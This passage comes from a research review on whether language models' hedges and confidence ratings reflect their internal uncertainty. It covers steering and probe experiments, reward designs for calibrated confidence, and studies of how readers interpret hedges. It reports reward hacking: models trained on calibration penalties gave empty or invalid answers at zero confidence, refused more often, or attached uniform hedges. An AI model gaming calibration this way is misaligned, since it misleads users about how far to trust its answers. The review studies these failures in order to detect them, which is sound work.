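What remained of stated confidence still predicted whether the model would abstain, but it predicted whether the answer was right no better than chance. What remained of token probability predicted both. Kumaran concludes that confidence ratings contain a separate component, a readiness to commit to the answer.

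His reasoning assumes that noise in the rating does not affect the later decision. If the model found a wrong answer convincing both times it evaluated it, the same mistake could raise the rating and lead the model to commit. The remainder would then predict the decision but not correctness, as Kumaran found. The analysis therefore rules out ratings that are only token probability plus their own random error. It does not distinguish a readiness to commit from a mistaken estimate of correctness that affects both the rating and the decision. In either case, part of the rating predicts whether the model will commit to an answer, not whether the answer is right.

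### What happens inside the model after it answers

Other experiments have located where in the text a model forms its rating. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) considered whether a model works out its confidence only when it reaches the request for a rating, or does so just after the answer and retrieves the result later.

In one experiment, researchers took Gemma 3 27B's activations at the line break after an answer it had given a low confidence rating and inserted them at the same point after an answer it had given a high one. The model then rated the second answer lower, although the question and answer had not changed. Inserting activations from another highly rated answer did not have this effect. The activations after the answer therefore carried information about confidence that influenced the rating.

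The researchers then blocked the model from using certain parts of the text when it produced its confidence rating. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant position. With a short prompt, blocking the line break after the answer changed about 21% of ratings. Both results are consistent with the model forming its confidence just after the answer and retrieving it later.

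A model's stated confidence is more than a summary of the probabilities behind its answer. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in confidence ratings, while the activations after the answer explained 38%. Changing activations just before the model began its answer had no effect on the rating.

A rating therefore resembles the confidence people feel after answering, whereas a hedge at the start of a sentence is more like the feeling of knowing, which comes before the answer. These results may not apply to such a hedge, because the state they identify forms only after the answer. They may be more relevant to reasoning models, which often reach an answer in their reasoning trace before writing the reply that contains the hedge.

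In his later study, Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's activations just after its answer, before any mention of abstaining. One probe had an AUROC of 0.94 for predicting whether the model would later abstain, while another had an AUROC of only 0.66 for predicting whether the answer was correct. At the end of the question, before the model saw the answer options, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53, so much of the information about whether it would abstain appeared only after the question. The activations after the answer also fell into two distinct groups, the smaller of which contained 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% on which the model later abstained.

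### Changing activations in Gemma 4

To test whether Gemma 4 uses the information the probes found, Kumaran also changed the activations directly, a method called steering. Researchers average the activations at a given point for two groups of answers, such as those with high and low ratings, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction. Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model runs makes them more like those of one group or the other.

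Kumaran calculated one direction from ratings and another from token probabilities. The two partly overlapped, so he removed the shared part from the rating direction. He then added what was left while Gemma 4 decided whether to commit to its answer.

Steering towards low confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence made it abstain less often, but the effect was smaller, perhaps because it rarely abstained to begin with. The part of the token probability direction that did not overlap with ratings also affected whether it abstained. The decision to abstain therefore seems to depend both on the evidence for the model's answer and on something specific to ratings.

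The experiment does not show that giving a rating causes the later decision, because Kumaran changed activations that may underlie both. It also covers only one model. In Gemma 3, the two directions were too similar to separate this way. However, an earlier study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), showed that Gemma 3 abstained less when steered towards high confidence and more when steered towards low confidence.

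### Steering hedges and refusals

In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) used steering to change models' wording rather than their ratings. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered short factual questions, with a prompt that encouraged them to express uncertainty. Another model then scored how uncertain each answer sounded. The researchers found a steering direction by comparing activations at the end of the questions that had produced the most uncertain wording with activations at the end of those that had produced the least.

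Adding this direction made all three models sound less certain, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. A direction calculated from one set of questions had the same effect on two others. Hedging therefore depends, at least in part, on a state already present before the model writes its answer. But how uncertain the models sounded was only moderately related to semantic entropy. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.59 on one set of trivia questions and 0.05 on questions that included many obscure subjects.

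Ji and colleagues then used steering to match how uncertain the model sounded more closely to its semantic entropy. When their method predicted a false answer, they added the direction in proportion to the gap between the two. The table shows the percentage of questions with each result before and after steering, averaged over three question sets.

| Model | Confident false answers | All false answers | Correct answers | Refusals |
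|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 32.4 → 25.7 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 46.9 → 35.4 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 48.1 → 43.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 29.7 → 27.0 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

Confident false answers fell by about 30% on average, only partly because the models hedged more. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell by 10.1 percentage points. Only 3.4 points came from adding hedges to false answers. The other 6.7 came from giving fewer false answers, mostly because the model refused to answer. The direction may therefore control refusal as well as hedging. Ji and colleagues note that, without steering, the models rarely expressed uncertainty unless they were refusing.

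Adding random directions also reduced confident false answers, which suggests that some of the improvement came from disturbing the model. On trivia questions, random directions reduced Llama 3.1 8B's rate from 23.3% to 20.1%, almost to the 19.0% achieved with the hedging direction. On the other two sets of questions, the hedging direction worked much better than the random ones.

### Why ratings and accuracy come apart

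A model's activations may contain a good estimate of whether its answer is right, even if its stated confidence doesn't use that estimate. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained separate probes to predict accuracy and stated confidence in three models of similar size. The cosine similarity between the directions learned by the accuracy and confidence probes was below 0.04, on a scale where 1 means identical directions, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite.

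Two quantities can be related even if their directions in a model's activations are nearly perpendicular, because activations can hold similar information in several forms. Miao and Ungar's steering results are stronger evidence about what affects confidence ratings. Steering Mistral 7B along a confidence direction changed its average rating on mathematics problems from 65% to as low as 23% or as high as 99%.

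In another comparison, how closely the accuracy and confidence directions aligned depended on the prompt. When Qwen2.5 7B only rated its chance of solving a problem, they were weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and gave a rating in the same response, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Hedges also appear in the same response as the answer, so they could be affected in the same way, but Miao and Ungar did not test them.

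They also found that after instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B gave an average rating of 88%, which a direction calculated from the base model could still reduce to 11% or raise to 96%. Tuning had therefore left much of the mechanism behind the ratings in place, even if it raised the model's usual rating.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of two small instruction-tuned models that push confidence ratings upwards. They took wrong answers that the models had rated highly and replaced them with the correct ones. This should have made the models more inclined to give a high rating, but sometimes it made them less inclined, and they used these cases to trace the source of the inflated ratings.

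The researchers found that removing 3,000 of more than 500,000 connections eliminated 74–79% of the models' preference for high ratings over low ones. Many of the same components were important on different sets of questions, which suggests that the models have a general bias towards high ratings. However, the researchers identified these components using cases in which confidence had moved the wrong way.

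Steering these components reduced calibration error on full sets of questions but did not always make the ratings more informative. When Zhao and colleagues increased the steering strength for the Llama model from 0.5 to 0.6, its calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.020, but the average squared gap between its ratings and the actual results (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) rose from 0.146 to 0.161. The stronger steering brought the ratings closer to the model's overall accuracy but made them worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

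### Whether uncertainty causes the words

The second condition for an honest hedge is that the model's uncertainty affects its internal state and that this state affects its words. Models meet this condition only in part. The steering experiments give good evidence for the second link, including for hedges in the models Ji and colleagues tested. The evidence for the first link is weaker. In Kumaran's experiments, the state behind a rating was more closely related to whether the model would commit to its answer than to whether the answer was correct. The state behind hedging only partly tracked semantic entropy until Ji and colleagues connected the two themselves.

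An indirect connection would not by itself make a model's hedges worse than human hesitations, because people's feeling of knowing is also an inference. Koriat attributes that feeling to how readily fragments of an answer come to mind. Kumaran likewise suggests that models may infer confidence from cues such as how easily they generated an answer, but researchers have yet to identify those cues. In the models that answered without reasoning, the ratings, whatever cues shaped them, predicted correctness less well than the token probabilities the models had already computed.

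It is also unclear whether people's confidence predicts their decisions better than it predicts their accuracy. Kumaran notes that studies of human confidence have typically not compared the two on the same answers, so this weakness may not be unique to models.

Readiness to commit to an answer also differs from the internal confidence that faithful calibration requires, which is how likely the model is to give the same answer if asked again. A model could stand by an answer that it would rarely repeat. "I am confident" would then correctly predict that the model will stand by its answer, but misrepresent its uncertainty.

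## How to train hedges that match internal uncertainty

Developers who want to train a model to hedge honestly must first decide whether its hedges should match its internal confidence or the chance that its answers are correct.

Hedges can be trained to match a model's internal confidence, so that "probably" indicates how likely the model is to give the same answer again. This requires only a set of questions, because the model's own answers supply the training target. But a model that always names Sydney as Australia's capital will learn to express certainty in that wrong answer. Hedges can instead be trained to match correctness, so that "probably" indicates how likely the answer is to be right, which is usually what readers want to know. This requires questions with known answers, and what the model learns from them may not hold for other kinds of question.

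A model trained to match its stated confidence to how often it is correct can also meet that target by attaching its average accuracy to every answer, even if, when asked repeatedly, it gives some answers every time and others only once in ten tries. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to earlier methods in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* and instead train models to hedge in line with their internal confidence.

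### Fine-tuning a model on its own hedged answers

Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, has five steps:

1. Sample ten answers to each question.
2. Estimate the model's confidence in each answer from the share of the other nine that do not contradict it.
3. Look up the phrase for that level of confidence in a fixed table.
4. Insert the phrase, either by having another model work it into the sentence or by adding a short sentence such as "It is likely."
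5. Fine-tune the original model to produce the hedged answers.

The table draws on a meta-analysis of the probabilities people attach to such phrases.

| Confidence | Phrase |
|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | Impossible |
| 0.1–0.2 | Almost impossible |
| 0.2–0.3 | Unlikely |
| 0.3–0.4 | Somewhat doubtful |
| 0.4–0.55 | Possible |
| 0.55–0.7 | Likely |
| 0.7–0.8 | Quite likely |
| 0.8–0.9 | Very likely |
| 0.9–1 | Certain |

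Suppose six of the ten answers name hockey as the Stanley Cup's sport and four name lacrosse. Each hockey answer agrees with five of the other nine (56%), so it becomes "It is likely that the Stanley Cup belongs to hockey." Each lacrosse answer agrees with three of the other nine (33%), so it becomes "It is somewhat doubtful that the Stanley Cup belongs to lacrosse." Six of the ten training examples still name hockey, so a model that reproduced them perfectly would name each sport as often as before and change only its hedges.

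The phrases at the bottom of the table produce some odd replies. If no other sample supports an answer, the model learns to write "It is impossible that..." followed by its own answer. On PopQA, one trained model called its own answer impossible or almost impossible 54% of the time. A user who asks who directed a film is then told only who supposedly didn't direct it. "Impossible" is also too strong for an answer that the model may give as often as one time in ten. When Eikema and colleagues used a different set of phrases, with "highly improbable" at the bottom, faithfulness improved slightly. Developers can therefore choose more sensible wording without making the hedges less faithful.

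### Results and the check on the answers

Eikema and colleagues trained three models on 5,654 PopQA questions. Preparing the data took 15 hours, and fine-tuning each model took about 2.5 hours on one NVIDIA H100 processor. The table shows faithfulness on other PopQA questions, measured by cMFG, which averages over levels of internal confidence.

| Version | Tülu3 8B | OLMo2 7B | OLMo2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
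| Original model | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Original model, asked to hedge | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Trained, phrase added at the end | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Trained, phrase worked into the sentence | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

A model that always sounds half sure can score 0.75, so the best of these scores alone does not prove that the hedges follow confidence. But the trained models did vary their wording. OLMo2 13B used all nine phrases when they were worked into its sentences, from "impossible" in 34% of answers to "certain" in 2%. A rank correlation between wording and confidence would measure how well it chose among them.

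Adding the phrase at the end worked less well than making it part of the sentence, perhaps because the less natural wording is harder to learn. For OLMo2 13B, 196 of 932 answers with the phrase at the end had faithfulness below 0.5, compared with 50 when it was part of the sentence. In 72% of the 196, a plain statement came before "It is impossible" or "It is almost impossible". This contradiction could confuse readers and cause the judge model to score the wording incorrectly.

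Training also made some answers less faithful. When the hedging phrases were worked into the sentence, 94 of the 932 answers got worse, and the largest drops were on questions where the model was confident. The original model already sounded certain on those questions, so training could improve little, and any unnecessary hedge made the match worse.

Eikema and colleagues checked whether training had changed the answers themselves by sampling 20 answers to each PopQA question from OLMo2 13B before and after training. They grouped the answers by meaning, ignoring hedges, and measured how much each group's share had changed. Even two sets of samples from the same model differ by chance, so they used that difference as a baseline. The trained models differed from the original only slightly more than this baseline. Adding the phrase at the end changed the answers less than asking the original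 model to hedge.

Accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points on three sets of trivia questions. But the scoring counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it, so "It is impossible that Woody Allen directed it" would have counted as correct for a film he directed.

The hedges transferred well to similar questions. OLMo2 13B scored 0.76 and 0.77 on the two sets of trivia questions it had not trained on. Liu and colleagues, in their 2026 work on metacognitive feedback, applied the same method to other models and tested them on a more varied set of ten tasks, including mathematics. Average faithfulness was 0.66 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.67 for Qwen3-8B, on the variant of the score that covers only the model's own range of confidence. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 55% to 38%, a much larger loss than in the original tests.

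A model that hedges on rare names would also do well on other trivia, so good transfer between trivia sets does not rule out this shortcut. Developers can test for it by checking whether the model hedges on obscure facts that it answers consistently.

### Why a squared penalty favours honest reports

When a model is trained on correctness, each answer is either right or wrong, so no example contains the probability that the model should have stated. Scoring rules, which forecasters have long used, get around this by giving the model the best score on average when it reports its actual confidence.

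Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q. The rule deducts (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The model cannot change p(1 − p) by stating a different number. The other term, (q − p)², is smallest when q = p, so the model minimizes its average penalty by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 0.6, the average penalty is 0.33 for stating 0.9 and 0.24 for stating 0.6.

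The penalty needs to be the square of the gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the penalty were the gap itself, a model with a 0.6 chance of being right would receive an average penalty of 0.48 for stating 0.6, but only 0.4 for stating 1. The model would then learn to claim certainty about any answer more likely to be right than wrong.

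Even with the squared penalty, a model can score well by avoiding useful answers. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, reporting that confidence honestly brings an average penalty of 0.24, but a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 brings no penalty. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained with the squared penalty alone learned to give empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy.

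They solve this by adding one point for a correct answer. The expected reward for an honest report is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

The logarithmic rule also favours honest reports, but its penalties can outweigh the point for correctness. It deducts −ln(q) for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The table shows the average reward for an honest report under each scheme.

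| Chance of being right | Squared penalty only | Point for correctness, squared penalty | Point for correctness, logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.75 | −0.19 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under the logarithmic penalty, a model with a 50% chance of being right scores higher by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting confidence 0. Damani and colleagues tested this with a game in which models had to predict the next random draw from five options after being shown up to five earlier draws. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty almost always gave an invalid answer with confidence 0, while the one trained with the squared penalty kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. On realistic questions, however, the logarithmic penalty did not cause this behavior and worked only slightly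 worse than the squared penalty.

### What these rewards achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. For each question, the model reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of what might be wrong, and stated a confidence between 0 and 1. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six other datasets, including trivia, mathematics and science.

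| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | HotpotQA AUROC | Other accuracy | Other calibration error | Other AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correctness, separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for correctness, squared penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

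Adding the penalty lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point and almost eliminated the calibration error there. It also made the stated confidence more informative, raising the AUROC from chance level to 0.69. Training a second model to judge the answers worked nearly as well on HotpotQA but transferred less well.

The improvement came mainly from the reward rather than the written analysis. When the researchers asked the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the model trained with the penalty had to answer without writing an analysis, its error rose only to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long.

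A calibration error of 0.21 on other datasets is still large. The model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question, so its ratings for them added up to more than 1. It also learned to state numbers rather than hedges. A developer could convert the numbers into phrases, but those phrases would describe the estimated chance of being right, and someone would have to test separately whether they matched the model's internal confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combination of rewards and draws on confidence stated during the reasoning as well as with the final answer.

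### Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback

Liu and colleagues use a similar reward but compare stated confidence with internal confidence instead of with correctness. The model writes a score from 0 to 1 after each sentence. During training, it generates 32 responses to each question, and a judge model measures internal confidence by checking how far they support each sentence. If a sentence has a stated confidence of 0.9 but an internal confidence of 0.6, its reward is 1 − (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.91. Additional, smaller rewards for correctness, factual calibration and the right format discourage the model from giving worse answers.

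Liu and colleagues introduce a bonus for predicting how faithful the scores are. They show the model its own response and ask how confident it is, from 0 to 1, that its stated confidence matches its true confidence. They then compare this prediction with the share of sentences whose scores are within 0.1 of the estimated internal confidence. If half of the sentences meet this standard and the model predicts 0.9, its accuracy at judging itself is 1 − (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.84.

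This kind of reinforcement learning strengthens responses that score better than the others in their group. If a response is more faithful than average, the method multiplies the faithfulness part of this advantage by 1 plus the accuracy of the self-judgement, which would be 1.84 in the example and 2 for a perfect prediction. The method doesn't apply the multiplier to responses with below-average faithfulness, because the faithfulness part of their advantage is negative and multiplying it would penalise them more heavily the better the model had judged itself.

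Training uses the 1,000 PopQA questions on which, by the model's own estimate, its hedges matched its confidence best, and the 1,000 on which they matched worst. Finally, another model replaces the scores with hedges. The table shows average faithfulness over ten tasks.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
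| Metacognitive prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuning on hedged answers | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Reinforcement learning without the bonus | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Reinforcement learning with the bonus | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| With the bonus, scores rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Accuracy rose from 31% to 41% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 55% to 57% for Qwen3-8B. On PopQA, the stated scores followed internal confidence whether it was low or high, whereas the original models and those fine-tuned on hedged answers matched it poorly when it was low. This result is better evidence than the averages are that the scores depend on internal confidence.

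The bonus probably matters less than one would expect from the largest improvement Liu and colleagues report, 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning. That figure comes from Qwen3-8B, which became slightly less faithful than the original model when trained without the bonus. For the other three models, the bonus added 0.07. Some of this gain may have come from reinforcing good responses more strongly, whether or not the model judged itself well. Giving every above-average response the same multiplier would separate the two effects.

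The results also overstate how well the training transfers. Liu and colleagues describe it as training on one dataset, but before the reinforcement learning they fine-tuned each model on examples from all ten test tasks. These examples taught the output format and also contained scores based on the model's sampled answers. Without this step, Qwen3-8B averaged about 0.69 instead of 0.83, little better than with the simpler fine-tuning method. Llama 3.1 8B fell much less, to about 0.80.

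Other experiments by Liu and colleagues show which choices mattered:

- Choosing the 2,000 questions at random reduced average faithfulness from 0.84 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.83 to 0.76 for Qwen3-8B.
- Replacing PopQA with questions about mathematics, hallucinations or answerability gave averages of 0.80 to 0.81.
- In early tests on Llama 3.1 8B, removing the reward for correctness reduced accuracy on PopQA from 39% to 27%.
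- In the same tests, penalising the plain gap instead of its square reduced faithfulness from 0.65 to 0.57.

### Whether a rewriter's hedges are the model's own

Liu and colleagues use a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to put hedges into words, and the model they train never learns to do this itself. Gemini receives each response with 20 candidate phrases per sentence, taken from human ratings of how sure such phrases sound. It picks suitable phrases and rewrites the text for the intended audience.

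Hedges written by a second model can still be honest signals, provided that they vary with the first model's confidence and depend on it. The rewriter makes the hedges depend on the confidence score by design, and faithfulness hardly changed after rewriting. Qwen3-8B rewrote about as well as Gemini, so the rewriter does not need to be particularly capable. The link between the score and the first model's internal state is weaker. Training makes the two agree, but only an intervention on the internal state could show that the score depends on it rather than on features of the question.

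A separate rewriter makes the signal less durable, because a company could make answers sound surer without changing the trained model. It could, for example, edit the list of phrases so that a score of 0.6 became "almost certainly". The rewriter could also drop a hedge or alter a fact, although its instructions forbid this. Evaluators therefore need to test the complete system that users see, and test it again whenever the rewriter or its instructions change.

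In return, the separation makes the wording easier to adapt. Three graduate students compared 120 sets of responses with those from models fine-tuned on hedged answers. They preferred the rewritten hedges 98% of the time for variety and naturalness, 95% for helpfulness and 96% for fitting the context. However, they judged only how well the responses seemed to communicate uncertainty and did not have to use the hedges to decide which answers to trust.

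Developers could also skip the training, sample many answers to every question a user asks, and have a rewriter add the matching hedge. The hedge would then depend directly on the model's answers. But the system would have to generate perhaps 20 extra answers each time, which training is meant to avoid.

### Training with a simulated listener

A hedge can match a model's confidence and still mislead its reader. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) addressed this in *LACIE* by adding a listener model to the training. A speaker model wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions, and the listener decided whether to accept each one. The researchers removed the answer from each response, so the listener had to judge by how the speaker sounded.

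They then trained the speaker on pairs of responses, using these preferences:

- The best outcomes were a correct answer that the listener accepted and a wrong answer that the listener rejected.
- A correct answer that the listener rejected was worse.
- A wrong answer that the listener accepted was worst of all.

This method can change more than a model's hedging phrases, because a confident tone or a convincing detail may also influence the listener. For Mistral 7B, the listener's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.54 before training and 0.74 after. Training on correctness alone raised it only to 0.58, so most of the improvement came from including the listener.

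Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also tested the method on five people, who judged answers to 100 trivia questions. On questions they didn't already know the answer to, the participants accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model and 17 from the trained one. The number of correct answers they accepted hardly changed, from 31 to 30. This is direct evidence that training can help readers, though the sample was very small.

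Part of the benefit probably came from the model refusing to answer. In the larger automatic test, Mistral 7B declined to answer 25% of the time after training, up from under 1%, even though none of its training examples contained a refusal. The trained model could also be rude when it expressed high confidence. Asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it answered "December" with a stated confidence of 100% and added "Pearl Harbor. Duh."

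Eikema and colleagues describe a related method from the same year by Band and others, for longer texts with several claims. It started with summaries of a model's sampled answers, then used reinforcement learning to make hedges reflect how often the claims were correct. Later rewards, like those of Damani and colleagues, score a stated number directly. They need no listener, but the model does not learn from them how its wording will affect a listener.

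### Making the claim less specific

A model can also handle uncertainty by making a less specific claim. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) gives the example of a model that is unsure which US city is the largest. Instead of answering "Possibly Los Angeles", the model could say that the largest is a coastal city, which is true whether the answer is Los Angeles or New York.

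One method samples answers, starts with the most common one, and adds others that are close to it. At each stage, a model writes a claim that covers the answers added so far. The method uses questions with known answers to decide how broad the claims must be to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. The researchers also train a model to produce the final claim in one step.

The resulting claim is easy to check, and readers don't have to interpret "possibly". But they lose the model's best guess and cannot tell from "a coastal city" how sure the model was of Los Angeles. Broader claims therefore suit readers who can use a less precise answer, such as a decade instead of a year, better than those who need a specific fact to look up. The limit on errors also holds only if new questions resemble those used to set it.

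### Cost, transfer and accuracy

| Method | Target | What training needs | Results on other tasks | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on hedged answers | Internal confidence | Questions and ten sampled answers to each | Good on similar trivia, weaker on varied tasks | Little change in the original tests, a large loss of accuracy for Qwen3-8B |
| Squared penalty | Correctness | Questions with known answers and 32 responses to each | Better than other methods tested, but calibration error of 0.21 | Accuracy about the same |
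| Metacognitive feedback | Mainly internal confidence | Known answers, 32 responses to each question and a judge model | Good on ten tasks, with examples from all ten in training | Accuracy the same or higher |
| Simulated listener | Correctness and the listener's decision | Known answers, ten responses to each question and a listener model | More truthful but less informative on questions about misconceptions | Many more refusals from some models |

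Fine-tuning on hedged answers takes the fewest resources of the four methods for making hedges follow internal confidence, and it is the only one that needs no answer key. It is a sensible starting point for short factual questions if the developer replaces the phrases at the bottom of the table. Metacognitive feedback gives better results on varied tasks, but each training run used six processors, and a second model must then turn each reply's scores into words.

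The squared penalty is a better choice if known answers are available and users mainly want to know which answers to check. It also suits models that already undergo reinforcement learning for correctness, because the developer only has to extend the reward. A developer could then use a listener to choose the wording, although none of these researchers has tested that combination.

### How training fails and how to notice

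The simplest failure is adding the same hedge to every answer, which rewards for faithfulness do not prevent. Researchers can detect this by counting the phrases a model uses or plotting its wording against its internal confidence. Training the model to give numerical confidence first, as Liu and colleagues do, avoids repeated phrases, but the numbers can also cluster. Damani and colleagues' model, after training for correctness alone, gave almost all of its answers a confidence above 0.9.

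Good calibration can hide the same problem. In one experiment, Damani and colleagues started with a model trained for correctness and applied the squared penalty only to its analysis and stated confidence. Its calibration error fell to 0.08, but its AUROC was only 0.53. The model had learned roughly how often it was right, but its confidence ratings barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Developers should therefore check how well the ratings make that distinction, as well as the calibration error.

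Some models improve their scores by answering fewer questions. The model that gave empty answers with confidence 0 is an extreme case, and the rise in refusals after listener training is a milder one. Reporting correct answers, wrong answers and refusals as shares of all questions reveals this change, which would be hidden if faithfulness or accuracy were measured only on the questions a model answers.

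A model can also match its confident wording by becoming more consistent. Suppose it answers "hockey" 60% of the time and states a confidence of 0.95. It could close the gap by stating 0.6 or by answering "hockey" 95% of the time. The second change may be welcome if "hockey" is right, but if it is wrong, the model now makes the error nearly every time, and repeated sampling is less likely to expose it.

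Training can make a model's hedges match its internal confidence by changing the hedges or by changing the confidence, for example by making its answers more consistent. Fine-tuning on hedged answers does not reward changing the confidence, because the developer calculates the targets before training starts. Metacognitive feedback can reward either change, because it estimates internal confidence from the model's current responses throughout training. A faithfulness score rises in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Liu and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring because the average squared gap between internal confidence and correctness fell from 0.33 to 0.26 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.31 to 0.19 for Qwen3-8B. That would be unlikely if training had mainly made wrong answers more consistent. A direct test would sample answers to the same questions before and after training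 and compare how much they vary, separately for questions the model gets right and wrong.

If the reward depends on another model acting as judge or listener, the trained model may learn wording that works on that model but not on people. For example, a tone that makes a listener model accept correct answers could annoy people or have no effect on them. Scoring the results with a different judge model will catch some of these cases, but only tests with people can show whether the wording works for readers.

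Later training can also stop a model's hedges from matching its internal uncertainty. If a developer fine-tunes a model on new facts, its answers may become more consistent while its hedges still reflect its old uncertainty. Training on the preferences of raters who dislike hedges could remove the hedges altogether. Developers should train the hedges last, or measure them again each time the model changes.

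## How to test whether readers understand a model's hedges

A model's hedges can match its internal confidence and still mislead people, because readers interpret words like "possibly" differently. Suppose a model writes "possibly" whenever its internal confidence is about 0.7. A reader who takes the word to mean 40% will reject answers that the model would usually repeat if asked again. Training with a simulated listener does not rule this out, because the listener is another model and may not read the word as people do.

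Average ratings can hide how differently readers interpret a hedge. Suppose half of all readers take "possible" to mean 20% and the other half take it to mean 64%. The average is 42%, so a model that uses the word when its internal confidence is 42% would get a perfect faithfulness score, even though every reader would misjudge that confidence by 22 percentage points.

### How much readers disagree

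People differ widely in the probabilities they attach to phrases like "probably", but Ulmer and colleagues note that each person tends to use them consistently. Someone can therefore learn what a colleague means by "probably", but a model uses the word with millions of strangers who may interpret it differently. People also take a phrase to mean a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one, so they may interpret the same hedge differently in two answers that the model is equally sure of.

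In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked three raters per language to judge whether GPT-4o's phrases expressed weak, moderate or strong certainty. Agreement between raters was 0.45 in English, 0.37 in Japanese and 0.26 in Mandarin, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers chose these raters partly because they had agreed with the researchers on a trial set, so ordinary readers may well disagree more.

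The dataset of human-rated hedges that Tao and colleagues published in 2025 covers far more wordings than earlier surveys, but their filter for careless ratings makes it poorly suited to measuring how much raters disagree. The filter kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average that reliable workers gave. Only about a quarter of the ratings passed, whereas about two-thirds would have if everyone's ratings had followed the same bell-shaped distribution.

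The filter would have removed even an attentive reader who took a hedge as much more confident than intended, which is a misunderstanding evaluators need to measure. Evaluators should exclude people for failing attention checks, never for unusual readings.

Numbers would remove some of the ambiguity. Ulmer and colleagues report that people tend to prefer giving uncertainty in words but receiving it in numbers. However, readers who see the same number can disagree about what it measures. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight regular AI users. Some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between interpretations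 during the interview.

### Less trust or better choices

Hedges may make people accept fewer answers of every kind, or fewer wrong answers in particular. Both effects reduce the number of wrong answers people accept, but only the second shows that readers learn something from where the hedges appear.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. In two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

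| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
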